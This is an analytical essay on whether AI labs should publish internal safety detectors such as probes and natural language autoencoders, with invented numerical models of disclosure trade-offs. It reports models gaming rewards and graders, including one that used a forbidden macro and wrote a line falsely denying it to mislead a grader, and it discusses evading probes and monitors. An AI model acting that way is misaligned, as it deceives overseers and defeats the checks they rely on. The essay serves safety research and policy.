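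Kutasov and colleagues reported that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test. The model could plausibly have learned to recognize such situations from that training, even if nobody had published the test.

Artificial details can reveal a test to a model even if its training data never mentioned that test. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. The experiment with rewritten prompts also suggests that artificial details matter, but it can't rule out an effect of training data, because a rewritten chemistry question looks more natural and also less like the published original, which the model may have memorized.

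Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a line in the prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but explanations of its activations showed that it knew about the reward and suspected an alignment test. The researchers then edited an explanation to describe even numbers as penalized, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so its answers depended partly on its belief about the reward, which came from the prompt rather than a paper.

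A more worrying case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The explanations suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it. Any model trained with a grader can learn to anticipate one, so this behavior doesn't depend on published research either.

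### Text about AI research as training data

Training text can change a model's behavior, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ethical advice. But they chose that text and trained the model on it directly, whereas a research paper is mixed in with far more text. If the paper contains 20,000 tokens and the training collection contains 10 trillion (both figures are invented but plausible), the paper makes up one part in 500 million. Repeated discussion of the paper elsewhere could increase its influence considerably.

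An experiment with an invented paper is more relevant to the question. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about a fictitious study attributed to the University of Oxford. The study supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases while hiding that it was doing so.

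When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an autoencoder to this model, the explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the autoencoder's training text didn't mention it. AI agents with access to the autoencoder could also find out why the model misbehaved without searching the model's training data. What a model learns from an academic paper can thus remain available in its activations while it shows the behavior the paper describes.

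The experiment doesn't show that reading was enough to cause the behavior, because the researchers also trained the model to exploit the biases. It also doesn't show that a model could use what it has read to evade a probe. Adding chocolate to a recipe requires only control over words, as does leaving content out of written reasoning, which AISI found models can do. A direct test would give a model a description of a probe, ask it to avoid detection and measure how much the detection rate fell.

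The same study contains a small example of a published test losing value. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI agent to investigate the altered model because it didn't know the paper by Marks and colleagues. An agent that knew the paper could have recalled the answer instead of finding it. As developers train newer models on more recent text, researchers may have to use weaker agents or design a new test.

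To measure how much test awareness comes from publications, researchers could give a published test and a similar unpublished one to two models, one trained before the first test became public and one trained after. Suppose the older model suspects either test 20% of the time, while the newer one suspects the published test 60% of the time and the unpublished one 45%. Suspicion rose by 40 points for the published test and 25 for the unpublished one, so the estimated effect of publication is 15 points. That estimate would be too low if reading about the published test also helped the newer model recognize the unpublished one. Chen and colleagues' comparison of published anomalies with computer-generated ratios has the same weakness.

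### Measuring a detector before and after publication

None of these studies measured the same detector on the same deployed model before and after the detector's publication. AISI compared successive models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared prompts and alterations on a single model, and Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes at one point in time. So none of these studies provides a figure comparable to the 58% decline that McLean and Pontiff measured for return anomalies.

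A company could measure the effect of reading a paper by recruiting two similar groups of testers to attack the same model and giving the paper to only one group. For example, if the probe caught 75% of attacks by testers who hadn't read the paper and 60% of attacks by testers who had, then reading it lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points for people of that skill. The test wouldn't measure how many real misusers read such papers.

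To follow real misuse as well, the company would have to keep the detector unchanged for months, but it would not want to leave a known weakness in place for an experiment. It could instead run the old probe alongside its replacement and record what the old one would have flagged, without acting on it. This would cost almost nothing extra.

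## Deciding what to disclose about safety-relevant mechanisms

A laboratory that finds a reliable internal signal for cheating or misuse has to decide what to publish without knowing how much publication would weaken the signal. Researchers who debate such decisions worry that publication may help people misuse AI, and that it may help companies build more powerful AI before anybody knows how to control it. An argument that settles one worry is often irrelevant to the other.

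### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first held back its larger versions, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Its critics also used ideas from computer security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack.

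Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think AI researchers relied too heavily on the comparison with software flaws. They suggest asking what attackers and defenders would each know without the publication, and what each could do with it. Some attackers would discover the finding themselves or hear of it from others, and some could not apply it even if they read it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can use a finding but would not otherwise have learned of it. These are mainly capable groups when a laboratory releases a new idea, but finished code helps people who could never have written it.

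Defenders gain from disclosure only if a repair exists and can reach the people who need it. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locking system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it over the internet.

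Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they recognize. This reason hardly applies to a detector that a company can replace for all its users at once.

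Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's other points do apply. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the model's most recognizable articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to give detection systems away freely. They also expect large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to discover a useful insight themselves. If these companies would soon find it anyway, publication helps them little.

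Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers deciding whether to publish something risky ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group can say it. Their proposal is a sensible way to set a norm, but a laboratory estimating the effect of one paper still has to consider what rivals are about to publish.

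### Findings that could speed up AI development

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) worry mainly that understanding a network will show people how to make it more capable. They know of two papers on improving models that were motivated by Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. They found few other examples, but this doesn't reassure them much, because interpretability may have been too weak to help with anything and they expect its usefulness for safety and for capabilities to grow together.

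They therefore decide case by case. They would first show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, since nobody can take it back once it is online, but would widely publish another example of a known mechanism. They also expect a handful of findings to account for most of the good and harm. A researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

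Hobbhahn and Chan rate detection methods such as probing as less risky because these rarely lead to new model designs. But they warn that organizations might train models against published tools for detecting deception, and they want to keep some tests in reserve. Publishing a probe can therefore have drawbacks even if it is harmless by their main standard.

Hobbhahn had earlier made a more optimistic case in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, which draws on biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without showing anyone how to make a virus more dangerous. By contrast, a researcher who creates a deadlier virus in order to study it has certainly created a danger and may never find a defense. Hobbhahn thinks most interpretability tools are more like the vaccine:

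- Someone who sees that a model is dangerous can act immediately, for instance by switching it off, while someone who wants a more capable model still has to work out how to use the information.
- The tools work on existing models, so researchers don't have to build a more powerful one to develop them.
- Developers can improve a model by trial and error, but they can hardly rule out deception without looking inside it.

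Hobbhahn accepts that a detailed understanding of one specific phenomenon may offer almost no such advantage. The refusal direction in open-weight models is a clear example. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) says the tools "cut both ways", since an adversary can also use a method for finding and steering a behavior. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore more convincing for tools that only read activations than for tools that change them.

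One reader objected that a future AI, having trained on the whole internet, will already know how a published tool works and how to manipulate it. There is little evidence for this. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's monitoring, one commenter mentions preliminary evidence that models struggle to evade probes.

Nate Soares argues for eventual secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. In 2023 he thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights, and that closing it would slow its growth. But he expects that if researchers ever understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will find serious capability improvements first, and would have to stop publishing before then. He would like a network across organizations whose members share their results freely and promise not to use them to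 advance capabilities.

It is hard to know when to stop publishing, because the importance of an insight often becomes clear only after others have built on it. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post suggests setting up confidentiality agreements early, so that researchers don't lose time arranging them when they need them most.

### The case for openness

A reply to Soares argues that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine that one great insight will solve interpretability. If progress comes from better tools, it depends on many people using them. Cars and programming libraries improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if that meant anyone could easily look inside their own models.

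Openness also lets others find mistakes. Readers can spot the sign error in Arora and colleagues' study of decoy computers only because the paper prints the averages behind the calculation. Interpretability needs the same scrutiny. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that the results of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders depend on which layer the autoencoders read, and that explaining a single activation can take hundreds of tokens. It still describes the method as useful in audits for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then check by other means. Anyone with the code can test such criticisms.

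Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers take more care with work they expect to publish, and that people new to the field rarely see privately circulated documents. Sharing findings only privately would probably favor people already at leading laboratories, including those with the strongest commercial reasons to misuse what they learn.

Public accountability requires a different kind of openness, one that helps outsiders judge how a company's models behave. In the discussion of OpenAI's monitoring, one reader wanted a breakdown of which kinds of misconduct were common, which were rare but severe and which had never occurred. The commenter who doubted that models could evade probes worried about revealing exactly what share of outputs OpenAI monitors. A company could satisfy both by publishing the breakdown but not the exact share, which would mostly help someone planning to avoid detection.

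Neel Nanda, who contributed an opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, opposes secrecy and thinks researchers should usually avoid work that would be harmful to publish. Stephen Casper gives similar advice. This advice suits someone choosing a research project but is less helpful to a company that needs a detector for its own service. An unpublished detector still protects people, so the risk of publishing it shouldn't stop the company from building it.

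### What companies publish

Anthropic's release of its natural language autoencoders in May 2026 is a recent example of broad disclosure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method with training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also announces an interactive website for trying them, made with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia (2026) invites outsiders to train and submit their own autoencoders.

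Anthropic would probably have gained little by keeping the method secret. A researcher named Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method, and Neuronpedia lists several earlier projects that the autoencoders build on. Releasing a trained autoencoder for Claude would be much riskier than publishing the method, because its two halves are both adapted from Claude and would give outsiders much of what they need to run a version of Claude.

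Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes unfinished work in *Circuits Updates* (2026), which asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Publishing at this stage brings criticism early, but it suits minor findings better than the fundamental insights that Hobbhahn and Chan would first circulate privately.

Companies have also published a good deal about the design of their live detectors. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes read every layer and judge the user's message together with the answer, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and only the user's input. Anthropic's probes target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's target cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor mainly by its function. The monitor reviews a model's full sequence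 of actions and can pause the session so the user can look more closely.

Research papers don't usually list what they leave out, so outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind, for example, left out the exact layer for security, for commercial advantage or to save space.

### What the rules require

The European Union and California have rules on what companies must say about their safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), but the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

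Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI write a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would make a safeguard less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the full report, except for redactions that national security laws require, and can also ask for a detailed description of the safeguards.

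The code partly provides for detectors that become less effective over time. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. A paper that explains how to evade an important detector could provide such grounds. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

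*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

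SB 53 also requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

California's approach lets the public know that something has been left out, while the EU code lets a regulator read the omitted material. A company could do both voluntarily by marking each omission in its public summary and giving the full text to an official who can check the reason for it. Both sets of rules cover risk documents, so laboratories still decide for themselves what to put in a research paper.

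### What the evidence favors at each level

A laboratory should usually disclose that a mechanism exists. That fact alone does little to help misusers disguise a request, and it prompts other developers to check their own models for the same problem. The main exception is a safeguard in open-weight models, such as the refusal direction, because people who know it exists can find and remove it with standard methods.

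Publishing the method also seems right in most cases. Fitted probes can work poorly on a new model, especially if they predict the model's own conduct, so other laboratories often gain more from the method than from someone else's fitted probe. Outsiders need the method to check the result. Methods are also often the hardest thing to keep secret, as Chalnev's independent work suggests. The greatest risk is that a developer will carelessly train against the signal. Goodfire's experiments suggest that a paper could reduce this risk by explaining which training methods damaged the probe and which left it mostly intact.

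Releasing a detector for an open-weight research model lets others check its published detection rate, and withholding it achieves little if the training data are public. Outsiders have little legitimate use for a live service's detector because they don't have the model's activations, but people planning misuse might test it on a similar open model to look for ways to disguise their requests. The evidence therefore favors releasing detectors for research models and giving auditors controlled access to detectors for live services.

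The case for withholding the operating details of a live detector, such as its threshold and the share of traffic it covers, is stronger. Suppose a company reviews a random 10% of sessions. It has an 88% chance of reviewing at least one of a misuser's 20 sessions, so a misuser who knows the rate might stop after two or three. Other laboratories would learn little from the rate, because they have to choose their own.

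Test results are harder to classify. The public needs detection and false-alarm rates to judge a company's claims. A single overall rate doesn't tell misusers how to avoid detection, but a breakdown by type of attack might. For example, Kramár and colleagues showed that multi-turn attacks were the main weakness of their selected probe. That finding helps other developers see where to improve, but it also gives misusers a reason to spread out their requests. A company could publish the breakdown for a research version and delay the one for its live detector until it has fixed the worst weakness.

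### Four laboratories and one finding

Whether to publish depends on how much other laboratories would gain. To extend the earlier example, suppose four laboratories each face 1,000 harmful sessions a month. One has the new detector, which catches 80% of misuse, and the other three have detectors that catch 40%. All these figures are invented.

If the laboratory withholds its finding, it catches 800 misuse sessions and the other three laboratories catch 400 each, for a total of 2,000. If it publishes and all the others adopt the detector, each laboratory catches a share of 0.8 − 0.6r of its misuse sessions, where r is the share of misusers who learn about the detector and can adapt. At r = 0.3, the four catch 2,480 sessions. Publishing and withholding catch the same number at r = 0.5, and withholding catches more when r is higher.

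The result also depends on how many of the others adopt the detector. If k of them do, publication changes the total by

400k − 600r(1 + k)

Each adopter gains 400 sessions from the better detector, and each laboratory that uses it, including the first, loses 600r to misusers who adapt.

| Other laboratories that adopt it | Sessions caught at r = 0.3 | r at which publishing and withholding tie |
|---|---|---|
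| 0 | 1,820 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,040 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2,260 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2,480 | 0.50 |

If no other laboratory benefits from a finding, publishing it is worse than withholding it whenever anybody adapts to it. Other laboratories could easily get no benefit from a detector that works only on one company's model, or one that they don't have the staff to install.

Publishing gains less if some laboratories would have found the signal themselves, as Shevlane and Dafoe expect of large companies. Suppose two of the three laboratories would have built an equally good detector without the paper, and misusers would not have adapted to it. Withholding then yields 2,800 sessions, more than the 2,480 from publishing at r = 0.3, and the two options tie at an r of only 0.17. Misusers might also have found a disguise for the first laboratory's detector without the paper. If a tenth of them would have done so,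 withholding in the original example yields 1,940 sessions instead of 2,000, and the tie rises slightly to r = 0.525.

Counting sessions also treats all misuse as equally harmful. At r = 0.3, publishing catches 840 more sessions by people who don't adapt and 360 fewer by people who do. That is 480 more sessions in total, but publishing still causes more harm than it prevents if a session by someone who adapts is more than 2.3 times as harmful as one by someone who doesn't. Skilled misusers could plausibly be that much more dangerous.

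### Delay, private sharing and a detector in reserve

A laboratory can delay publication while it prepares for the likely reaction, much as coordinated disclosure gives a software vendor time to write a patch. But a delay leaves other laboratories without the finding. At r = 0.3, the four laboratories miss 480 more sessions for each month of delay, and waiting has no benefit if the first laboratory could improve the detector just as quickly after publishing. At r = 0.6, immediate publication would catch 1,760 sessions a month, and waiting would catch 240 more a month until the improvement is ready.

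Delaying disclosure is therefore most useful when a weakness is serious, many people could exploit it immediately, and the company can fix it soon. If nobody is working on a fix, delay only postpones the harm. A fixed deadline, as in software security, keeps the delay from becoming permanent.

Sharing the detector privately with the other three laboratories does much better in this example. If the detector doesn't leak, the four together catch 80%, or 3,200 sessions a month. Even if it leaks immediately and 30% of misusers adapt, they catch 2,480 sessions, the same as with publication.

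Sharing the detector only within the group mainly harms those outside it. Suppose smaller developers also face 1,000 harmful sessions each and catch 40% of them. At r = 0.3, publication would let each of them catch 220 more, while the four large laboratories would together catch 720 fewer than with secret sharing. Publication would therefore catch more sessions overall if at least four smaller developers used the detector. Private sharing also excludes independent researchers who might find the detector's faults, and the members could all end up missing the same kinds of harmful session. A member might also train its models against the detector, so members should agree on how they may use it.

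Auditors and regulators can be part of such a group without competing with its members. The AI Office already receives unredacted reports under the EU code, but to test a detector, an auditor would need to run it on fresh cases, not just read a description of it. The auditor would also need enough technical staff to notice when the company's test cases were too easy.

A laboratory can also publish one detector and keep another in reserve, to catch what the published one misses and to preserve an independent test. Suppose the first laboratory publishes its detector and catches 620 of its own 1,000 sessions at r = 0.3. Its unpublished detector normally catches half of what the published one misses. If disguises don't affect the unpublished detector, it adds 190 sessions, for a total of 810. If every disguise that beats the published detector also beats the unpublished one, it adds only 70,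 for a total of 690. The protection therefore depends on whether the two detectors use different signals, as well as on keeping one secret.

The reserve detector has other drawbacks. It adds false alarms and gives other laboratories no protection, and outsiders can't check how well it works. To use it as an independent test, the company must also keep it out of training and model selection. An auditor could hold the detector and report only whether a model passed, but that would make it harder for the company to learn what went wrong.

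### The numbers nobody has measured

Nobody has measured r for a published internal detector. An estimate would have to count all misusers who change their behavior because of the finding, including those who copy a disguise from somebody who read the paper. Nobody knows how often live detectors catch these adapted attempts either. The 20% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 50%, detection would be 0.8 − 0.3r, and publication with full adoption would be better at any r below 1.

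The benefit to other laboratories is just as uncertain. There are no public figures on how many adopt a published detector, how much their detection rates improve or how soon they would have found something similar themselves. Researchers also haven't measured how harmful adapted attempts are compared with ordinary ones, or how often publication leads a developer to train against a detector and damage it.

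The gain from adoption is probably the easiest of these to measure. Several laboratories could test their current detectors on a common set of attacks, then each build a detector from the published method and test it on the same attacks at the same false-alarm rate. They could do this without revealing thresholds or real users' conversations. If detection barely improved, the main security benefit of publishing would be small, and even a low r could outweigh it.
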